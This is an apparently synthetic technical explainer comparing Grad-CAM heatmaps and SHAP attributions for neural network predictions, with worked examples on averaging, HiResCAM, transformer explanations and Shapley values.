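# Combining Coarse Saliency Maps and Fine-Grained Attribution to Explain Neural Network Predictions

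## What do a coarse heatmap and a fine-grained attribution each claim?

Grad-CAM and SHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a coarse heatmap, which is a low-resolution map of the regions that support the prediction, enlarged and laid over the input image. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) produces an attribution, which is a number for each input feature, such as a pixel, giving its contribution to the prediction. Researchers who build classifiers for medical scans and other uses often run both methods on one model and describe them as complementary. Whether they are complementary depends on what each method's numbers mean, and explaining that requires a few facts about neural networks.

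### From pixels to class scores

A photograph shows a horse, with a photographer's tag in the lower left corner. A computer stores it as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers each (red, green, blue), or 150,528 numbers in all. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers to produce one number per class. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often three positions wide. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Most networks then set negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

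The grid of results from one filter is a feature map, and the numbers in it are activations. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 feature maps, which together form the input to the next layer. Filters in later layers therefore respond to combinations of simpler patterns that form an ear, a hoof or lettering. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right labels, and the network learns whatever patterns help it do that, without anyone specifying them.

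The network also repeatedly halves the width and height of the feature maps, for instance by keeping only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block. Five halvings reduce the photograph's 224 × 224 grid to 7 × 7, or 49 positions, so one step across the final map corresponds to 32 pixels across the photograph.

Each cell also depends on pixels outside its own 32 × 32 square. The patch of pixels that affects an activation is called its receptive field. It is 5 × 5 after two filters of width three, 10 × 10 after one halving of the resolution and one more such filter, and it keeps growing in later layers. Neighbouring cells in a late layer have receptive fields that overlap heavily, so a high value in one cell may come from evidence some way outside the square that the enlarged heatmap colours in.

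The number of positions matters in practice. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, and blamed the 7 × 7 grid of a network called GoogLeNet for its poor boxes. A version that they cut back to a 14 × 14 grid missed the object in 43.0% of images, against 49.3% for the original, although it was slightly worse at naming the object. (They also added a layer and retrained, so the finer grid may not account for the whole gain.)

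What remains is to get from feature maps to classes. In the simplest design the network averages each feature map over all its positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages:

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Here $F_k$ is the average of feature map $k$, $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects it to class $c$, and $S_c$ is the class score, also called the logit. Other designs put more layers between the feature maps and the score. The score can be any real number, and a final softmax step converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to one. Explanation methods mostly work on the score because, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out, the probability of "horse" also goes up when the scores of other classes go down. An explanation of the probability therefore mixes evidence for horses with evidence against other classes, such as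 cows.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when an input or activation changes slightly. If the gradient for a pixel is 0.2, then raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all pixels and for the activations in every feature map in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues treated the network as approximately linear near one image, $S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b$, and took the magnitude of each gradient in $w$ as the importance of its pixel.

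However, a gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose that the "horse" score rises with the amount of visible mane up to a point and then levels off. In a photograph with plenty of mane, the gradient is zero, yet painting over the mane would lower the score a lot. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, with a network that plays the video game Breakout. The large gradients lay around the ball rather than on it, in the places where a ball would have changed the network's output most. This caveat is relevant to Grad-CAM, which uses gradients with respect to feature maps, and to some fast versions of SHAP, which use gradients with respect to pixels, although both do more than read off the raw gradient.

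### What each output asserts

A Grad-CAM heatmap for "horse" on a 7 × 7 layer consists of 49 numbers, none of them negative. Anyone who presents it is claiming, roughly, that in this network, at this layer, the regions with high numbers support the class "horse" more than the regions with low numbers. The numbers rank regions by support, but they are not amounts of class score and generally do not add up to anything in particular. The older method CAM (class activation mapping) is an exception. It works only on the simple design above, where the class score is itself a sum over positions, so its cells do sum to the score. Because Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, a blank region may have had no bearing on the score or may have counted against "horse".

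A coarse heatmap also doesn't show why the network chose one class over a similar one. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a picture of a dog and a cat, where the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat but doesn't show what makes it a tiger cat to the network. The paper then multiplies the heatmap point by point with a fine-grained gradient picture, which makes the stripes, ears and eyes stand out. Combining coarse and fine maps therefore dates back to Grad-CAM itself, although the fine map came from a gradient method rather than SHAP.

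An attribution commits its presenter to more. It gives each feature a signed amount, in units of the class score, relative to a baseline, which is the reference input (or set of inputs) that stands for the feature being absent. In the notation of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the prediction for an input with $M$ features decomposes as

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

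where $\phi_0$ is the baseline prediction and $\phi_i$ the attribution of feature $i$. This is completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. To put invented numbers on it, let the "horse" score be 8 for the photograph and 2 for a plain grey image. There are 6 units to share out, and the result might be +3.5 for the horse's head, +1.5 for its legs, +2 for the tag and −1 for a fence.

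A network cannot run on a photograph with a hole in it, so a baseline has to fill the place of a missing feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of the image. Changing the baseline changes the attributions, even when the network and the photograph stay the same. If the blurred photograph scores 5, for example, only 3 units are left to share out among the features. With a baseline of zeros, black pixels cannot receive any credit because they already equal the baseline. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to switch to a different rule in the lowest layer for their Atari games, where most of the screen is black.

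The features need not be pixels either. SHAP values depend on predictions with different subsets of the features present, and the number of subsets doubles with every feature added, so evaluating them all is infeasible for the 50,176 pixels of the photograph. The image can instead be cut into superpixels, groups of adjacent, similar pixels that count as one feature each. Lundberg and Lee describe this for LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction and "removes" a superpixel by painting it with the average of its neighbours. With 49 superpixels, the average superpixel has 1,024 pixels, the same area as one 32 × 32 cell of the heatmap. The attribution is then no finer than the heatmap, although its borders follow the picture better, but it still differs in its sign, unit and baseline.

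Neither output is by itself a claim about causes in the world. If both mark a shadow on a lung scan, that is evidence about the classifier, not about whether the shadow has anything to do with the disease. Sarpong and Commey go further and separate attribution from the effect of intervening on a feature, because most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and those become causal only under assumptions that researchers seldom state. *Explainable Temporal Deep Learning for EEG‐Based Depression Detection Using Resting‐State Brain Dynamics*, which applies Grad-CAM and SHAP to brain recordings, warns against reading causal mechanisms into the results.

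### Faithfulness and localisation

The tag in the corner of the horse photograph comes from a real case, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007. This benchmark has 9,963 photographs, and about a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag. One classifier was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that pools statistics of local image patches and feeds them to a linear model. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through a model and divides it among the pixels. It attributed the convolutional network's score to the horse and rider, but most of the Fisher vector classifier's score to the lower left corner, where the tag was.

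A heatmap like that could be wrong, so they tested it. Cutting the tag out of horse images considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The tag was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the model was meant to use.

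*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, from localisation, the degree to which it overlaps the object that people have marked. The map that marked the tag is faithful but fails on localisation, because the box that people drew goes around the horse. A map that outlined the horse would score perfectly on localisation but misdescribe the classifier. A poor localisation score can therefore come from a bad map or a bad model. Determining which requires a further test, such as cutting the tag out of the horse photo or pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari and checking whether the prediction changes.

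Convolutional networks can also learn shortcuts. The one in the same study had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding at the image borders, which for aeroplanes is mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, and found it only after grouping similar heatmaps by computer. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports the horse effect again in a deep model that treats horse pictures as anomalies among ordinary ones. The heatmaps again highlighted watermarks, as well as bars, grids and fences.

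### Two lines of work

Heatmap methods grew out of attempts to see what goes on inside convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to display the input patterns that excite a given feature map, and a simpler test that covers part of the image and measures the change in the classifier's output. The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues followed within weeks. They were detailed and took little compute, but pixel-level gradient maps can look nearly the same for "dog" and "cat", a weakness that Selvaraju and colleagues pointed out in two closely related methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. CAM solved this by weighting the feature maps differently for each class, but it required a particular network design. Grad-CAM then derived the weights from gradients, so it worked on ordinary networks without retraining. The conference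 papers on CAM and Grad-CAM appeared in 2016 and 2017, respectively.

Fine-grained attribution comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Several groups later applied it to models, treating features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee unified this work in 2017, showing that six existing methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, share the additive form above, and that only Shapley's division satisfies completeness and two other conditions. The approach is not limited to images. SHAP can also be applied to a table of blood values, whereas Grad-CAM needs feature maps.

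### The claim that the two complement each other

Applied papers differ in what they claim for combining the two kinds of method. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion*, on skin lesions, calls its explanation methods "complementary rather than redundant". Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, gives the regions, and SHAP gives signed values for pixels. *Diffusion-augmented YOLO26-Swin cascaded framework with hybrid SHAP-CAM for autonomous power grid inspection* merges the two into one method to provide a "more comprehensive" analysis. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with Explainable AI for Lung Cancer Classification* (2025) says that the pairing builds clinicians' trust. *Choose your explanation*, a comparison on human movement data, finds the methods complementary "depending on the application's requirements", which is an argument for picking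 one of them. The slogan that Grad-CAM shows where and SHAP shows why is a stronger claim than any of these, since both methods assign numbers to places in the image.

The claim that a fine-grained attribution adds to a coarse heatmap can be read in different ways, which need different evidence. The easiest version to satisfy is that someone who already has the heatmap can learn more about the model from the attribution. SHAP values keep the sign of each contribution and Grad-CAM discards it, so SHAP adds information wherever part of an image counts against the class, provided that the SHAP values are accurate.

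If the claim that the two methods work better together is about test scores, it means that the pair, usually merged into one map, scores higher on some measure of faithfulness or localisation than either method alone. The guarantees that hold for each method do not carry over to the merged map. For example, multiplying SHAP values by a heatmap gives products that no longer sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. The merged map may still mark the right pixels, but its localisation score may also rise merely because the multiplication removes stray pixels from the background. If the classifier did use the background, the merged map is less faithful despite its higher score.

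The lung cancer paper's version of the claim is about people, so the evidence for it would have to come from their decisions, by showing that they find more faults or catch more wrong predictions. Trust is a poor substitute, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong diagnosis more readily when it comes with two pictures has more trust but makes worse decisions. Extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions either. A developer who sees that the heatmap highlights the photographer's tag already knows what to fix, and an exact number for the fence would not change the repair.

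## How does Grad-CAM compute a heatmap?

### CAM and global average pooling

Grad-CAM is an extension of CAM, which works only on the simple design from the previous section, where the class score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps. The averaging step is called global average pooling. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of positions, the class score is

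$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

Both expressions add the same products in different orders. The network sums over positions first. Summing over feature maps first instead gives one number per position, $M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$, and these numbers form the CAM heatmap. Their average over all positions equals the class score.

Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG do not pool in this way. They flatten the feature maps into one long list and pass it through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. No single weight connects a feature map to a class, so CAM has no weight to multiply each map by. To use CAM on these networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with a convolutional layer, global average pooling and one final layer, then retrain on 1.3 million images.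 The share of images misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, which needed two more convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%. The heatmap also explains the rebuilt network rather than the original.

Average pooling also encourages the network to detect more of an object, because each additional part it detects raises the score. If the network kept only the largest activation in each feature map, detecting one distinctive part would be enough for a high score. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways. With average pooling, its bounding boxes missed 43.0% of objects, compared with 45.3% for the other version, at about the same classification accuracy. So when a CAM heatmap covers a whole animal, this is partly because of how the network was trained.

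### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM replaces the weights $w_k^c$ with gradients, which exist for any ordinary network. The user starts by choosing a class and a convolutional layer. The class need not be the one that the network predicted, and the target need not be a class at all, since any output with a gradient will do. Selvaraju and colleagues took a network that answers questions about pictures and asked it for the colour of a fire hydrant. The heatmap for the answer "red" marked the red lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" marked the yellow cap. Choosing one target leaves out the others, so a heatmap for "horse" contains no information about how close "cow" came. (Finer-CAM, a later variant that Eshghi and colleagues describe, takes the difference between the scores of two similar classes as its target, and so shows what favours one over the other.)

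A forward pass gives the feature maps and the class score $y^c$. A backward pass from the score to the chosen layer then gives a gradient for every position in every feature map. With 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 positions, there are 100,352 gradients. Like the pixel gradients in the horse's mane example, these gradients miss evidence that the score no longer responds to.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each feature map to get one weight per map:

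$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This reduces 100,352 numbers to 512. It discards information about where in each map a stronger activation would have raised or lowered the score.

The next step multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and applies ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The sum doesn't show how much each feature map contributed to a cell, so a bright cell over the horse's head may be due to the ears, the bridle or the texture of the coat. ReLU then sets negative cells to zero, which discards the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by its effect on localisation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they counted an error whenever the network named the wrong class or the box drawn from the heatmap missed the object. Leaving out ReLU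 raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a good reason to drop negative cells when drawing boxes, but it doesn't show that those cells had no effect on the score. The same paper recovers some of the evidence against the class by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging, which marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

Finally, the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and lays it over the image in colour. Rescaling discards how large the numbers were, so a class with a negligible score can get as bright a heatmap as the top-scoring class. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog. They count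 this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is useful for locating objects, but it also means that a user cannot tell from the heatmap whether the network gave "boxer" a high probability.

Enlarging the map loses no information, but it fills the space between cells with smooth transitions that the network never computed. This interpolation gives a typical heatmap its rounded outline. Details smaller than a cell are already missing before the map is enlarged, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this is why their 14 × 14 maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

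### What averaging can get wrong

The averaging step is the most disputed part of the method, and a very small example shows why. Suppose that the last convolutional layer has a single feature map $A$ with four positions, and that the final layer has a separate weight for each position:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 4 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 12 − 2 = 10. The upper-left cell added 12 and the lower-right cell took away 2. Because the score is a plain weighted sum, the gradients equal the weights, and their mean is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives

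$$0.5\,A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap marks the lower-right cell, at half the brightness of the upper-left one, although that cell lowered the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping) multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and only then sums over feature maps:

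$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}12&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The cells sum to the score of 10, and ReLU leaves only the upper-left cell visible.

Changing the lower-right weight shows that averaging the gradients discards most of the information about how the final layer uses each cell. If the weight is 0, that cell has no effect on the score. The mean gradient is then 0.75, and Grad-CAM gives 3 and 1.5 in the two cells, which rescale to the same heatmap as before. If the weight is −3.5, the mean gradient is −0.125 and ReLU sets the whole heatmap to zero, even though the score is still positive (12 − 7 = 5).

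Draelos and Carin point out that Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by one number, so the map's contribution to the heatmap keeps the relative sizes of its activations and either keeps all their signs or reverses them all. If later layers use the same pattern differently in different places, Grad-CAM cannot capture the difference. With hundreds of feature maps, such errors may cancel or add up, and a reader cannot tell which from the heatmap.

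### When HiResCAM is guaranteed to be right

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks the locations that raised the class score, but only for the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. The proof is short. In such a network the score is

$$y^c=\sum_{k,i,j}w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b^c$$

The gradients equal the weights, so HiResCAM's products are the terms that the network adds up. Only the constant $b^c$, which is the same for every image, is not tied to a location.

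If such a network also has global average pooling before the final layer, the gradient for each feature map is the same at every position, so averaging doesn't change it. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer, apart from a constant factor that rescaling removes. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples, so their objection doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet with Grad-CAM on its last convolutional layer.

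Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for all other networks, including VGG with its several fully connected layers, or for earlier layers of any network. In these cases, the gradients only describe the slope of a more complicated function near one image. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gives class-specific heatmaps with such a guarantee for every network and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend networks to which CAM or the HiResCAM proof applies.

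To compare the methods, they had to remove the pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet. They measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the model used on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. The distance was zero for all 20 classes with HiResCAM and above zero for every class with Grad-CAM. The proof already establishes that HiResCAM's products give the locations used, so this is not an independent test, but it does show that the two methods differ in practice as well as in contrived examples.

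Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from the ResNet without being told which method had produced which. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14%. Grad-CAM's highlight was also judged larger more often for most other classes, but for potted plants the figures were 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also show chest scans in which a network had found lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap might have wrongly suspected that the network was using a shortcut.

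### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) ran the more independent test in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a VGG-like network whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 positions, and fixed at zero every weight leading from the bottom nine rows of these maps to the rest of the network. The lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, therefore cannot influence the prediction. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

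They then made 200 test images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. Half were joined from two photographs and half came from an image generator. They divided the heatmap's strength in the strip by its strength over the whole image, measuring both with the Euclidean norm. This ratio is 0 if the heatmap is blank in the strip and about 0.49 if it is uniformly bright. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the joined photographs and 0.216 on the generated images, so it highlighted part of the strip even though the network could not use it. HiResCAM scored 0 on both.

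The difference comes from averaging the gradients. They are zero in the bottom nine rows, so each feature map's weight comes entirely from the top five. Grad-CAM applies that weight to the whole map, including the bottom rows, where the map still responds to the animal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this for a much simpler network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a blind lower half. If it has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black. The proof covers only untrained networks, so they needed the experiment too.

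HiResCAM scored perfectly, but it could never mark a band of 82 pixel rows that the network could use. After enlargement, its heatmap was blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% was hidden from the network. The cells in the fifth row of the feature maps have receptive fields that reach far down the photograph, and the enlarged heatmap doesn't show this.

This also limits Draelos and Carin's guarantee, which applies to cells of the last feature maps, whereas people look at pixels. Even without the averaging, a cell's value may come from something outside the square it colours in.

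### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Several methods keep Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map but compute it differently. One of them, Grad-CAM++, addresses images with more than one object of the same class. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) found that Grad-CAM often marks only some of these objects. Their example has three feature maps of 80 positions each, with 15, 4 and 2 active positions. The gradient is 1 at the active positions and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. A pattern that covers a small area therefore gets a small weight and fades from the heatmap, even if each of its active positions matters as much as those of a larger pattern.

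Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

In the example, the coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ bring all three weights to 1. In general they depend on second and third derivatives. If $Y^c$ is the exponential of the class score and the layers after the feature maps are linear or ReLU layers, these derivatives reduce to squares and cubes of the ordinary gradient, so one backward pass is still enough. The disadvantage is that negative gradients are ignored, so a feature map whose gradient is negative at most positions and positive at a few still gets a positive weight. On the network with the blind strip, Grad-CAM++ did somewhat worse than Grad-CAM, at 0.288 and 0.285.

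Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do without gradients and run the network again for each feature map. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map to zero and measures the relative fall in the class score:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{y^c-y^c_{-k}}{y^c}$$

If the "horse" score falls from 8 to 6 without feature map $k$, the weight is 0.25. Score-CAM instead uses each feature map to mask the image. It enlarges the map to the image's size, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so only the regions where the map is active stay visible. A softmax over the network's scores for all the masked images then gives the weights.

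Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM measure an actual change in the output, so they can detect evidence whose gradient has dropped to zero. But unlike Grad-CAM, they need a baseline. Ablation-CAM uses a feature map of zeros, and Score-CAM uses darkened pixels. Score-CAM's softmax also makes all its weights positive, so it cannot treat a feature map as evidence against the class, whereas Ablation-CAM can.

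A layer with 512 feature maps needs 512 extra forward passes. Cai (2025) says in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that methods of this kind typically take hundreds of times as much computation as gradient-based ones. Eshghi and colleagues review various ways to reduce this computation. Cluster-CAM groups similar feature maps before running the network. ReciproCAM masks positions within the feature maps and reportedly runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM. gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick which feature maps to test, and runs about eight times faster than Score-CAM on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

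None of this removes the problem with averaging, because Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM still apply one weight to a whole feature map. In the 2 × 2 example all three draw the same picture as Grad-CAM, since any positive multiple of $A$ looks the same after rescaling. On the images with a blind strip, Score-CAM scored 0.199 and 0.185 and Ablation-CAM 0.210 and 0.208, only slightly below Grad-CAM. (ShapleyCAM, Cai's own method, takes its weights from an approximation to Shapley values.)

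### Choosing a layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing the heatmap from the last convolutional layer, because its feature maps respond to parts of objects and keep the spatial information that fully connected layers lose. On a picture of a tiger cat, the heatmaps highlighted the cat less and less accurately as they moved to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmaps hardly changed between most neighbouring layers but changed a lot wherever the network reduces the resolution. Heatmaps from the last group of layers still showed where a dog and a cat were, but those from earlier groups did not.

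These are judgements by eye about localisation, so they don't prove that the early heatmaps misdescribe the network, but there is a reason to distrust those heatmaps. An early filter may respond to edges of a certain slant all over the photograph. Those edges may support "tiger cat" on the animal's flank and count against it in the background, and Grad-CAM averages the two effects into one weight for the whole feature map. Using a single weight per map is therefore likely to do the most harm in early layers, which are also the only layers with fine resolution.

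LayerCAM tries to make use of them. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from a separate gradient picture, but LayerCAM gets it from the feature maps themselves by giving each position its own weight:

$$L^c_{ij}=\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)A^k_{ij}$$

It can then merge maps from several layers, so that early layers contribute outlines and late layers contribute the class. Eshghi and colleagues report that this improves localisation and segmentation over single-layer maps, although the result depends on the merging method.

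LayerCAM's formula is the same as HiResCAM's except that it drops negative gradients before the sum. If two feature maps contribute +5 and −6 at the same position, HiResCAM adds them to get −1 and leaves the cell blank, while LayerCAM keeps the +5 and marks the cell. As a result, LayerCAM's cells don't sum to the score, even in networks where HiResCAM's do (apart from the constant). Cai counts LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ among the methods whose ability to localise objects has been mistaken for an ability to explain predictions. That criticism seems fair if the purpose is to find out what the network used, but a map that covers more of the object may be better for providing rough outlines to train a segmentation model.

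The heatmap changes with the layer, so a published heatmap is hard to interpret unless the layer is stated. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods and found that many use different layers, input sizes, thresholds and post-processing. They ask researchers to report at least the model, layer, target, normalisation and number of forward and backward passes.

### Vision transformers

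A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, so Grad-CAM has no convolutional feature maps to weight. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each token with information from all the others, in proportions set by attention weights. Many designs add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and compute the class scores from it.

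The patch tokens still have positions, and a 224 × 224 pixel image gives a 14 × 14 grid of them, so one can treat each entry of the tokens as a feature map and apply Grad-CAM to it. The result is harder to trust than on a convolutional network, for two reasons. If the scores depend only on the class token, the patch tokens that come out of the last layer do not affect them, so the gradients with respect to those tokens are zero and one has to use an earlier layer. More seriously, self-attention can move information across the whole image in a single step. A token in the upper left may carry evidence from the lower right, so the receptive field, which is already wide enough to complicate HiResCAM, becomes the entire image.

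Another option is to display the attention weights themselves. Eshghi and colleagues warn against reading these as an explanation, because they show how tokens exchange information, not which tokens matter to the decision. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, doesn't fix this, because it treats the flow of information as linear and ignores the transformer's other operations. A method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf instead passes relevance for a chosen class backwards through the attention layers and the connections that bypass them, much as layer-wise relevance propagation did for the horse classifiers. It did better than attention maps alone in their tests, but it requires access to the model's internals and rules written for each type of component.

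Other methods change the transformer to produce class-specific maps. MCTformer has a separate class token for each class instead of a single shared one, and the attention between each token and the patches gives the map for that class. Prompt-CAM keeps a trained transformer and learns an extra input for each class. The attention from this input shows fine traits, such as those that distinguish similar bird species. As with the original CAM, these maps describe the modified model.

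Models such as CLIP raise a further difficulty because they have no fixed list of classes. The target is the match between the image and a piece of text, so rewording the text can change the heatmap. Some recent methods also use SAM, a general model for outlining objects, to sharpen their maps during training. Eshghi and colleagues point out that the final map partly reflects what SAM learned about object boundaries, and they ask researchers to report any such outside help along with the heatmap method.

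## How does SHAP assign credit to pixels and regions?

In its basic form, SHAP hides parts of the image, runs the network on what remains visible, and divides the resulting changes in the output among the parts. It needs no feature maps or gradients. The user chooses which parts count as features and what replaces a hidden part. Shapley's rule then determines how to divide the credit when the effect of one part depends on which others are visible.

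### Coalitions and Shapley values

Take a photograph of a horse and cut it into three regions: the horse's head (A), the rest of the horse (B) and the background (C). A coalition is any set of visible regions, including the empty set. A value function $v$ assigns a number to each coalition, in this case the network's probability of "horse" when only those regions are visible. With invented numbers:

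| Visible regions | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The head raises the probability by 0.6 if it appears alone, but only by 0.3 if the other two regions are already visible. Shapley's method reveals the regions one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one adds.

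| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.067 |

The averages are the Shapley values. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

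Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ runs over the coalitions that don't contain feature $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the head, this gives 0.6/3 + 0.3/6 + 0.7/6 + 0.3/3 = 0.467.

The head's value of 0.467 is an average of its effects in different situations, so it need not match the effect in any one of them. For example, covering the head in the full photograph lowers the probability by 0.3.

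Shapley's division is the only one that satisfies the four axioms Cai lists. Completeness requires the three values to sum to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The dummy axiom gives zero to a region that doesn't change the output, whichever other regions are visible. Symmetry gives equal values to two regions that always add the same amount to the output. Linearity means that if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, the attributions for the average score of two networks are the averages of the attributions for each network.

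Lundberg and Lee tested whether people would divide credit the same way. They told 52 people a story about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. The men score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn $5. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because the first two men split the credit for the first four dollars and the first man gets all the credit for the fifth. People's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. This suggests that people find Shapley's rule fair, but it doesn't show that a fair division of credit tells users what they need to know about a network.

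### The cost of exact values

Three regions have 8 coalitions, and $M$ features have $2^M$. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, the number of coalitions has 15,105 digits. Even 49 superpixels have about 560 trillion coalitions, which would take around 18,000 years to evaluate at a thousand images per second.

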